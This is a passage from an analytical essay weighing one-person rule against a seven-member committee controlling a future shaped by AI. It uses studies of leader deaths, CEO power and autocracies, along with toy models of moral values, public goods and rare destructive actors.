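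Easterly's objection matters for a committee because sharing power reduces only the variation that comes from the people in power. A country that exports only copper would suffer as much from a fall in the copper price under seven rulers as under one, unless the seven handled it better.

### When a leader dies

We can't measure a leader's influence by comparing growth before and after every change of leader. Voters often remove presidents during recessions, and coups are less common when the economy is growing quickly. A new leader who takes over after several bad years may get the credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

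Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, dealt with this by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths should have nothing to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations, which political or economic trouble might have provoked. Their records cover 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. The main test uses 57 natural or accidental deaths for which they had growth data.

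When a leader dies, the successor may be better or worse, so the average change in growth could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore checked whether growth changed by an unusually large amount in either direction. Their method tests how much leaders differ, rather than whether autocracy is good or bad on average.

Let σ² be the variance of a country's yearly growth around its usual rate. If leaders have no influence and each year's growth is independent, the difference between average growth in the *T* years before a death and the *T* years after it has a variance of 2σ²/*T*. Now let λ² be the variance of leaders' effects on growth, and let ρ be the correlation between one leader's effect and the next leader's. The variance of the difference rises to

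2σ²/*T* + 2λ²(1 − ρ).

For example, suppose yearly growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between average growth in the five years before a leader's death and the five years after would then have a variance of 10 from chance alone. If leaders' effects are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance rises to 14.5. Nobody could detect that increase from a single death, but it would probably show up across 57.

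Jones and Olken did find unusually large changes in growth. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 35% richer after twenty years than it would otherwise be. The deaths of autocrats changed growth, but the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The effects were especially large for autocrats who had no political party or legislature to contest their rule. This is about the closest comparison in this evidence between a single ruler and one who has to share power.

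The estimate of 1.5 assumes that a leader and his successor are no more alike than two leaders chosen at random, but many successors come from the same party or family as the leader they replace. If the correlation between a leader's effect and his successor's were 0.5, the same changes in growth would imply that leaders' effects had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

Easterly replies that leaders' effects on growth seem to fade. Using Jones and Olken's data, he found that only about 35% of a country's unusually high or low growth in the five years after a leader's death remained in the next five. He calls this result mainly illustrative, because later changes of leader could have affected growth too. He doubts that such temporary effects can explain a case like Singapore, which grew much faster than the rest of the world for decades.

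It is also hard to tell which leaders were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant. We would expect this when growth is so volatile. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 5.1 points, the ten-year average will have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points from luck alone, which is slightly more than the typical difference between leaders.

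Luck should matter much less under a ruler who never leaves, because good and bad years cancel out over time. If the difference between rulers lasts and luck is independent from year to year, the ruler accounts for about half the variance in average growth after twelve years and about four-fifths after fifty. But if Easterly is right that leaders' effects fade, even a permanent ruler might have only a temporary influence on growth. A ruler's influence on who has rights, or on whether a population survives, would not necessarily fade.

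### Powerful chief executives

Companies allow a similar test, and they differ much less than countries do in history, language and climate. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, studied data from 1992 to 1999 on 336 large American companies. They expected companies with powerful chief executives to have more extreme results, because less powerful executives have to compromise with colleagues who disagree.

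They used three signs of power: whether the chief executive had founded the company, whether he was the only top executive on the board, and whether he held the most important titles, such as both chairman and president. They then measured how far each company's monthly share returns differed from those predicted from overall market movements, adjusting for factors such as the company's age, size, debt and industry.

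| Sign of power | How common it was | Increase in unexplained movements in returns |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | 9% | 18.5% |
| Only top executive on the board | 29% | 4.6% |
| Holds the most important titles | 41% | Not statistically significant |

Founders' companies also had about 22% more volatile returns when Adams and colleagues looked only at variation over time within each company. The same company had both unusually good and unusually bad periods, which helps to rule out the possibility that some powerful executives are consistently brilliant and others consistently terrible.

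The founders' result is the strongest, but it may reflect founders' personalities as much as their power, since people who start companies may be bolder than people who climb to the top of existing ones. Being the only top executive on the board is closer to ruling alone than being a founder is, and its effect is much smaller. If two equally powerful and independent people averaged their decisions, the standard deviation of the decisions would fall by 29%. The effect on share returns should be smaller, since returns also depend on competitors, customers and other things executives don't control.

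All three signs of executives' power went with more volatile share returns in industries that gave managers a lot of discretion, such as industrial machinery, but power had virtually no effect on volatility in industries that gave them little, such as petroleum and coal products. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have far more discretion than any manager, so we might expect the difference between one ruler and several to be larger.

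Chief executives can also gain power by helping to choose the company's directors, but those who did so didn't have more volatile results than the others. Adams and colleagues note that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company, so even independent directors may have little say in its decisions. A ruling committee could have the same problem if its chair controlled what the other members heard.

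Unlike the studies of countries, this one found no clear harm on average. Founder-run companies were more profitable, and investors valued them more highly relative to their assets. Companies whose chief executive was the only top executive on the board were less profitable but also had higher valuations. Volatility might lead companies to give their leaders more power, but after further tests Adams and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with power causing the volatility.

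### Autocrats with and without colleagues

Democracies differ from autocracies in much more than how many people are in charge. They also have elections, independent courts and a free press, and a committee that controlled an AI might have none of these. A better comparison is between autocracies that one person dominates and autocracies in which a party, an army or a legislature restrains the leader.

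Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compare these two groups, which they call personalist autocracies (such as Mobutu's Zaire) and institutionalized autocracies (such as Singapore under the People's Action Party). In 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 1.37% a year in personalist autocracies, 2.31% in institutionalized ones and 2.4% in democracies. Growing one percentage point faster each year would make a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise be.

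Growth varied much more in both personalist and institutionalized autocracies than in democracies. Blattman and colleagues focus on the difference in average growth and don't test whether growth varies more under personalist rulers than under institutionalized ones. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that one-person rule is worse on average, which is different from Sah's claim.

They then adjust for lasting differences between countries, worldwide changes from year to year, and each country's recent income. With their preferred kind of data on who holds power, a country that becomes a personalist autocracy instead of an institutionalized one loses about 1% of its income in the first year. But in their main results, the loss is statistically significant for only two of their six measures of personalist rule. The measures often classify countries differently, and only some count Mao's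 China as personalist. A more consistent finding is that whenever autocracies did worse than democracies, the personalist ones accounted for the gap.

Their definition of a personalist autocracy is a problem for our question because it covers rule by either an individual or a small elite. A committee of seven with no party or legislature behind it could therefore fall into the same group as a dictator. Institutions that restrain the people at the top seem to help growth, and adding six people to the top may not create any such institutions.

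*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* also suggests that single-party autocracies grow faster than monarchies and personalist regimes, and that well-organised parties go with faster growth. These, too, are differences in averages. The evidence that restraints on autocrats reduce volatility is weak. Autocracies with capable, independent legislatures haven't had noticeably steadier growth than other autocracies. Autocracies with well-organised parties have had steadier growth, but the difference isn't reliable once we compare each country only with itself at other times.

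This seems to conflict with Jones and Olken's finding that an autocrat's death matters most where no party or legislature restrains him. Both could be true, because most of an autocracy's volatility comes from wars, export prices and other shocks. A legislature could therefore make the leader matter much less without making growth noticeably steadier.

### Repression and war

Economic growth is a poor guide to whether a ruler is cruel, so evidence on violence matters more here. In *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (2020), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Joseph Wright and Xu Xu studied dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. They measured how far each leader had concentrated power in his own hands each year, for example by taking personal control of the security forces. Repression tended to increase as leaders concentrated more power in themselves.

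That result concerns the average level of repression. The average could rise because most personal rulers are slightly more repressive, or because a few are far more repressive and the rest are no different. Only the second would make the outcome under an unknown ruler much less predictable. A frightened leader might also take more power because he already plans to repress his opponents. Blattman and colleagues write more cautiously that personalist dictatorships aren't necessarily more repressive than institutionalized ones.

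Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) compares how often different kinds of autocracy started military disputes with other countries from 1946 to 1999. It sorts regimes by whether one leader dominates and whether the people around him are civilians or soldiers. Autocracies in which civilian colleagues could punish the leader were no more likely than democracies to start a dispute. Regimes dominated by one person were more likely to start one, as were military juntas, in which officers share power.

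The juntas matter because they are real ruling committees. Weeks argues that civilian officials tend to be sceptical of war and punish leaders who start foolish ones, while officers are more likely to see force as necessary and effective. The juntas' aggression may therefore be another case of value correlation, seen across many countries rather than in a few notorious regimes.

Weeks also suggests that personal dictators start more conflicts partly because the people who win that kind of power are unusually willing to use force. If so, putting the same people on a committee might not make them much more peaceful. Her results, like those on repression, are average rates, so we can't tell from them whether dictators vary more than juntas in how peaceful or aggressive they are.

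Jones and Olken looked for that kind of variation by checking whether the frequency of wars changed more than usual after leaders died. They found no unusual change in either foreign or civil wars. But wars are rare, and Jones and Olken warn that they may have had too few leader deaths to detect an effect.

### Competence, luck and values

A country's growth depends on its ruler's competence and luck as well as on what he wants. A kind leader can ruin an economy with a foolish farm policy, while Soviet industry grew rapidly in the decade of Stalin's terror. Share returns are even less informative about values, since nearly all chief executives want their company's shares to go up.

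The samples are also too small to reveal much about rare kinds of ruler. If one leader in a hundred were exceptionally cruel, a sample of 57 leaders who died in office would have only a 44% chance of including one. Even if the sample included one, his cruelty might not affect growth, and if it did, the growth data would not distinguish him from a leader who was merely bad at managing the economy.

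None of these rulers had an aligned AI, and all of them depended on people who could refuse to obey. An AI that never refused would change how much each source of variation matters. Suppose the variance in outcomes under past autocrats was 100, with 80 from luck, 15 from differences in competence and 5 from differences in values. Averaging the decisions of seven independent rulers would divide the last two by seven, but the total would fall only to about 83. That reduction would be easy to miss in a study of growth.

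If AI removed nine-tenths of the variation from luck and incompetence, and the loss of all restraint made differences in values count ten times as much, a single ruler's variance would be 59.5. The future would be more predictable overall than under past autocrats, but nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about what the ruler wants. Seven independent rulers would reduce the total to about 15. These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate how sharing power could have had little effect on growth in the past and still have a large effect on a future ruled with AI, if the people sharing it didn't all want the same thing.

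## When a wider range of outcomes is worse

In the last example, replacing one ruler with seven independent ones cut the variance of outcomes from 59.5 to about 15. A smaller variance isn't good in itself.

Suppose one person in ten would use the future's resources extremely well, and everybody else would waste them. A single ruler then has a 10% chance of putting all the resources to good use. If seven people divide the resources equally, the average share that goes to good use is still 10%, but there is an 85% chance that the actual share is a seventh or nothing. Which arrangement is better depends on how value grows with that share. The table gives the average value of each arrangement, counting a perfectly used universe as 1 and a wasted one as 0.

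| How value depends on the share that goes to good use | Single ruler | Seven who divide |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to it (linear) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| As its square root (diminishing returns) | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| As its square (increasing returns) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Nothing below 90%, full value above | 0.10 | 1 in 10 million |

Someone with a linear view has no reason to prefer either arrangement. If returns diminish, the first seventh matters most, so it helps to have a committee, which gives seven chances of getting it. Someone who cares only about nearly perfect futures should choose the single ruler, because the committee produces one only if all seven members are exceptional.

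*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines the value of a future through gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one we could realistically achieve if having it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. These values already include our attitude to risk, so two prospects with the same average value are equally good, however widely their values vary. A wide spread in something else, such as how many galaxies go to good use, can still be worse.

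### Values with and without a limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that we could ever affect 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view, a perfect society that never left the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Someone with this view would give up what they call a "common-sense utopia", in which about a hundred billion people live happy, free lives around our sun, for a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

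Many people find this fanatical and conclude that value must be bounded, so that no world, however large, could be worth more than some fixed amount. Such a bound would imply diminishing returns, which seems to give them a reason to prefer the committee.

Whether a bounded view favours either arrangement depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, anything we do is a tiny addition to an enormous total, and small stretches of a curve are almost straight. On a square-root scale, for example, adding one unit to a million raises the total value by 0.0005, and adding two units raises it by almost exactly twice as much. A bounded view of this sort is linear in practice, so it gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

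The limit favours the committee only if it applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for us to get near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views with such a limit have serious problems, but they are even more dismissive of views on which value grows faster than resources. They set the threshold for a "eutopia" at 90% of the best achievable value, but they add that going from 10% to 20% is worth just as much as going from 90% to 100%, so the threshold is not a reason to gamble.

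### When suffering counts for more

In the earlier committee of seven, each member had a 2% chance of being cruel. Suppose that everyone else would use resources well, and that a unit of resources does *w* times as much harm when spent on cruelty as it does good when spent well. The weight *w* can be large because suffering matters more than happiness, because it takes fewer resources to produce, or both. If suffering matters ten times as much and takes a fifth of the resources to produce, *w* is 50.

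If both good and harm are linear, the average value is 0.98 − 0.02*w* under either a single ruler or seven members who divide the resources. When *w* is above 49, both arrangements are worse on average than an empty universe. Under majority voting, a cruel plan passes only about once in 190,000 times, and *w* would have to be about 190,000 before the average fell to zero. So the more suffering matters, the more we should care about the decision rule. But if there were a 10% chance that members carried out threats using a fifth of the resources, the voting committee would cause as much suffering on average as the single ruler.

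Bounded views are harder to work out, because there are two ways to combine good and bad. We can apply the limit to each separately and then subtract the bad from the good, or we can subtract first and apply the limit to the result. In the next table, we assume that a seventh of the future's resources is enough to reach any limit.

| How the view treats good and harm | Single ruler | Seven who divide | Seven who vote |
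|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear, *w* = 10 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Separate, with a limit on both | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Separate, with a limit on good only, *w* = 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Combined first, with a limit on both | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the single ruler does better than the seven who divide the universe, although bounded views were supposed to favour the committee. Once a seventh of the universe contains enough cruelty to reach the view's limit on badness, the other six-sevenths can at best cancel it out. Division raises the chance of at least one such region from 2% to 13%. Somebody who thinks a single torture chamber spoils a universe should therefore prefer one ruler to seven independent domains, and a vote to both.

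Moorhouse and MacAskill find a limit on harm implausible because, in a world already close to that limit, it would be worth adding any amount of suffering for a little extra good. They also object to combining good and harm before applying the limit. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of happiness, one additional happy solar system would turn a worthless universe into a nearly perfect one. That leaves the third row as perhaps the least implausible of the bounded views, and in that row division has an advantage of only 0.02 over a single ruler, whatever the value of *w*.

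Most of us aren't sure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The safe option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of the best future and 5% of extinction. The gamble gives a 70% chance of the best future, 20% of extinction and 10% of a dystopia. A committee that compromises by voting might resemble the safe option, and a lone ruler might resemble the gamble. If we use Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative values for each future and assume the dystopia is the worst future possible, the two options score as follows.

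| View | Safe option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or harm | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

If we weight the three views equally and average their scores, the safe option wins easily. But this assumes that the best possible future is worth the same on all three views, which is odd when value has no upper limit on one of them. If we assume instead that common-sense utopia has the same value on all three, every number in the first row becomes 8,000 times larger, and the gamble scores about 1,267 against 134 for the safe option. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a similar reversal when they match the scales another way, and they don't draw a firm conclusion.

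### Rare altruists and their rivals

*The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought in April 2026, assumes that the correct moral view is linear. It still finds a strong case for having many power-holders, because its toy model includes people who don't want much.

In the model described earlier, bodhisattvas and their rivals want the distant galaxies for incompatible purposes, while easygoers care mainly about a good life near home. Everyone starts with equal wealth, and space is allocated by auction. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours but ignore the rest, so the bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant galaxies cheaply and split them in proportion to their numbers. The value of the future equals the bodhisattvas' share.

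Let *p* be the chance that a power-holder is a bodhisattva, *q* the chance that they are a rival, and *N* the number of power-holders. Each of them is an easygoer with probability 1 − *p* − *q*, so the chance that at least one isn't is 1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. If nobody wants the distant galaxies, the value is zero. If somebody does, each such person is a bodhisattva with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so the bodhisattvas' average share is also *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many bidders there are. Multiplying the two gives the expected value:

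*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

Here are the results if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Power-holders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 |

A committee of seven does seven times as well as a single ruler, but it achieves less than 0.2% of what ten thousand power-holders would. On these figures, a committee is much closer to one-person rule than to rule by a broad public. Almost everything is lost under either a single ruler or a committee, because nobody in power wants to use the distant galaxies.

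The rates are guesses. Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying the share of people committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good (0.1 to 50%), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10 to 50%), and the share of those who start from the right intuitions (1 to 100%). This gives a range from one in a million to one in four. Rivals might be about as common, since they too must care about distant places and want almost unlimited resources.

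If we treat every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely, and assume that rivals and bodhisattvas are equally common, the expected value is about 2% for a single ruler, 8% for seven people, 37% for ten thousand and 50% for a million. The committee looks much better than it did, mostly because bodhisattvas might be common. If at least one person in 21 is a bodhisattva, and rivals are equally common, seven people achieve more than half of what an unlimited number would.

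The number of rivals also matters. If one person in ten is a rival but only one in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, seven people achieve about 0.05% of the possible value, and even a billion would achieve only 0.1%. If there are no easygoers, *p* + *q* equals 1 and the formula gives *p* for any number of power-holders. For example, if nine people in ten are bodhisattvas and the rest are rivals, a single ruler and a committee both achieve 90% on average. Herd, who expects most rulers to do well, would therefore expect little average gain from adding people unless they were much better than the ruler.

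The auction is an important assumption too. A lone bodhisattva on a committee of seven gets nearly all the distant galaxies only if the other six are willing to sell what they don't want. If the committee instead decides by majority vote how to use all of space, the bodhisattva is usually outvoted.

Forethought's most serious caveat is that its formula treats power-holders as if they differed as much as two randomly chosen living people. Seven colleagues who seized power together would probably be more alike. If they all share the same values, they count as one person, and the expected value falls back to 0.0001. Ten thousand power-holders split equally among fifty factions, with identical values within each, count as fifty people, which gives 0.005 instead of 0.43. Forethought expects this problem to be worse for small groups, such as the staff of one AI laboratory, than for a large class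 of wealthy people.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Easygoers might be rare if extreme wealth leaves most people with only linear preferences, such as a wish for endless copies of themselves. A lone bodhisattva would then have to compete with everyone else. But they might all slightly value the same thing, such as new worlds full of happy people. Forethought calls this a moral public good, meaning something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it.

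Suppose each person values a unit spent on their private project at 1 and a unit spent on the shared good at *m*, which is less than 1. No one acting alone will spend a unit on the shared good. If *N* people agree to move one unit each, each of them loses 1 and gains *mN*, so the deal is worthwhile only if *N* ≥ 1/*m*.

A committee of seven whose members value happy new worlds a fifth as much as monuments to themselves can gain from a deal in which each member gives up one unit of monuments to create one unit of happy worlds. Together they create seven units of happy worlds, which are worth 1.4 units of monuments to each member. If they valued happy worlds only a tenth as much as monuments, the seven units would be worth only 0.7 to each, and all seven would go on building monuments. A committee of ten with those values would break even. A single ruler with either set of values would build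 only monuments.

Forethought thinks *m* could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to one in a million, so adding people might keep helping until there are about a million of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which ten billion people have $100 trillion between them and each values simulations of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good. A single ruler with these preferences would spend $400 on ordinary comforts and everything else on simulations of himself. If the ten billion people split the money and didn't cooperate, they would spend $4 trillion on comforts, $96 trillion on simulations and nothing on the shared good. If they cooperated, they would spend $99 trillion on the shared good, because for each dollar one person moved to it, the whole group would move $10 billion. A committee of seven would move only $7, far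 less than the $5 billion needed to make the trade worthwhile for each member, so it would behave like the single ruler.

A small committee can more easily agree to fund a good that all its members value. Each person would rather keep their own resources and let the others contribute. Forethought considers a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, and calls it brittle because one refusal ruins it. If each person were 99% likely to sign, all of them would sign 93% of the time in a group of seven, but only about 0.004% of the time in a group of a thousand. Lowering the requirement to 90% of people doesn't solve the problem, since each person can then hope the deal goes through without them. People might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is currently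 the best solution. A committee that controls a shared AI could easily do the same by voting.

Members might also cooperate in smaller groups. Suppose all seven value happy worlds at a fifth as much as their own monuments, but four share a religion and value its temples at half as much. If those four build temples together, each gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 for every unit they contribute, more than the 1.4 they would get if all seven built happy worlds. The other three would get only 0.6 from building happy worlds together, less than the 1 they get from their own monuments, so they build monuments instead.

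These results depend on people's private wants being linear. Suppose instead that both private projects and the shared good have diminishing returns, so that each person's satisfaction is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus half the square root of total spending on the shared good. With 100 units of resources, the amounts are as follows.

| Who decides | Units spent on the shared good |
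|---|---|
| A single ruler | 20 |
| Seven people who don't cooperate | 3 |
| Seven people who cooperate | 64 |

The ruler tires of private projects and starts spending on the shared good. Seven people have seven sets of private wants to satisfy first, so if they don't cooperate, they leave much less for anything else. A committee that can't agree may therefore be worse than one ruler of the same character. The ruler can even do better than a committee that cooperates. If one unit fully satisfies each person's private wants, and *m* is too small to make the deal worthwhile, a single ruler spends 99 units on the shared good and the committee spends 93.

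Forethought also considers people who always spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes. Most people today behave roughly this way, since they rarely give more after learning that a charity is unusually effective. For people like this, neither cooperation nor the number of power-holders makes a difference.

A single ruler might also have an unusual reason to spend resources on the shared good. If reality contains a huge number of beings who reason as he does, his choice is evidence about what they will choose. Some decision theories treat that evidence as a reason to act, and Forethought calls the resulting behaviour evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the ruler built happy worlds, he would learn that many distant beings were probably doing the same. This would give him much the same incentive to contribute as members of a large public have when they cooperate, but only if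 he accepted the reasoning.

The values people share may also be bad. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, sadism and leaving vast regions of space as nature preserves. Suppose all seven members value punishing their enemies a fifth as much as building monuments to themselves. A ruler with those values would spend everything on monuments, but the committee would agree to spend everything on punishment rather than split the resources among seven sets of monuments. This could happen even if no member were very cruel. Forethought doesn't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but a committee drawn from one vengeful movement would be an exception.

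### When one destroyer is enough

Everything in the first model improves with more people until we add destroyers, who reduce the value of the future to zero if even one of them has power. Let *d* be the chance that a power-holder is a destroyer. Nobody is a destroyer with probability (1 − *d*)ᴺ, and the expected value becomes

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)ᴺ − (1 − *d* − *p* − *q*)ᴺ].

If bodhisattvas and rivals are again each one in 10,000 and destroyers are one in 100,000, the results are as follows.

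| Power-holders | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |

A million power-holders now do worse than a single ruler, because at least one of them is almost certainly a destroyer. A group of fewer than about 10,000 people probably doesn't include a bodhisattva, so a destroyer would have almost nothing to ruin, and adding people mostly raises the chance of a better outcome. A larger group probably does include one, so the main effect of adding people is to raise the risk of including a destroyer.

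Forethought makes what it calls a wild guess that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers. With the other rates fixed, the best number of power-holders then ranges from about 5,500 to about 50,000. Averaging over its guesses for all the rates, Forethought gets about 10,000. The other models give best numbers of up to a million, so its overall range is 10,000 to a million. It suspects the best number is higher still, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power, the illegitimate ways people get it, and the kind of people who get it.

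If a universe without bodhisattvas is worth nothing, even with billions of people living happily in it, then destroyers barely affect the comparison between one ruler and our committee of seven. The best number of power-holders falls below seven only if destroyers are more common than about one in seven. But someone with a bounded view might give common-sense utopia 0.8 of the best possible value, as in the table of views above. Suppose each power-holder has a 2% chance of being a destroyer. A single ruler then leaves that utopia intact 98% of the time, for an average value of 0.78, while seven people who can each act alone leave it intact only 87% of the time, for an average of 0.69. Bodhisattvas would have to be much more common than one in 10,000 for the committee to make up the difference.

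Forethought gives examples of how a single person might destroy that much. One is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another is a race to claim space so quickly that it wastes most of the resources. Some people, whom Forethought calls locusts, might value rapid expansion for its own sake, and others might threaten to trigger vacuum decay to extort concessions.

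In the most plausible case, power-holders have spread out through space and one of them secretly prepares the disaster. Even then, Forethought thinks the others would very likely foresee the danger. They could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment that everyone could verify. A committee that shares one AI already has a simpler safeguard, but it loses that safeguard if the members divide their resources, and the bodhisattva can do good only if they do. A committee could keep most of the benefit of dividing resources by letting members use distant galaxies as they like while one jointly controlled AI prevents anything that would spread beyond those galaxies.

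### The case for a single ruler

Unlike a single ruler, a committee can deadlock or its members can go to war with each other. On a linear view, seven people who divide the resources do no better on average than one ruler if none of them is an easygoer, so even a small chance of conflict makes the committee worse. If there were a 5% chance that the members fought and destroyed everything, the committee's average would be 5% lower. In the model with rare bodhisattvas, the committee's average without conflict is seven times the ruler's, so the committee would do worse only if it failed more than six times in seven.

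There is also a chance that the ruler is exceptionally good. This matters most if a good future requires someone to get many things right at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that failing badly on any one of them loses most of the value. A universe of blissful but identical people might score very high on happiness and almost zero on diversity. In a toy version with five factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above 0.48.

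Suppose a single ruler's future follows that pattern, while a committee of seven averages its members' scores on each factor and then multiplies the averages. If scores on different factors are independent, both arrangements average 0.03. A typical committee scores about 0.03 and a typical ruler only about 0.01, but the committee almost never comes close to 0.48.

The result changes if good judgement about one factor comes with good judgement about the rest. In the extreme case, each person has a single score that applies to all five factors. A single ruler averages 0.17, because a wise ruler gets all five right. A committee averages only about 0.05, because its compromise is worse than its wisest members' own judgement on every factor. Here one-person rule has both the wider spread and the much higher average. The committee could do better by letting its wisest member decide, but the members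 may not agree on who that is.

This argument assumes that the ruler is picked at random from the whole population. If people who seize power come only from the worse half, a single ruler averages 0.005, about a tenth of the average for seven people chosen at random. A committee of seven from the same half averages about 0.0015. In this example, choosing better people for a committee matters more than choosing between one ruler and seven.
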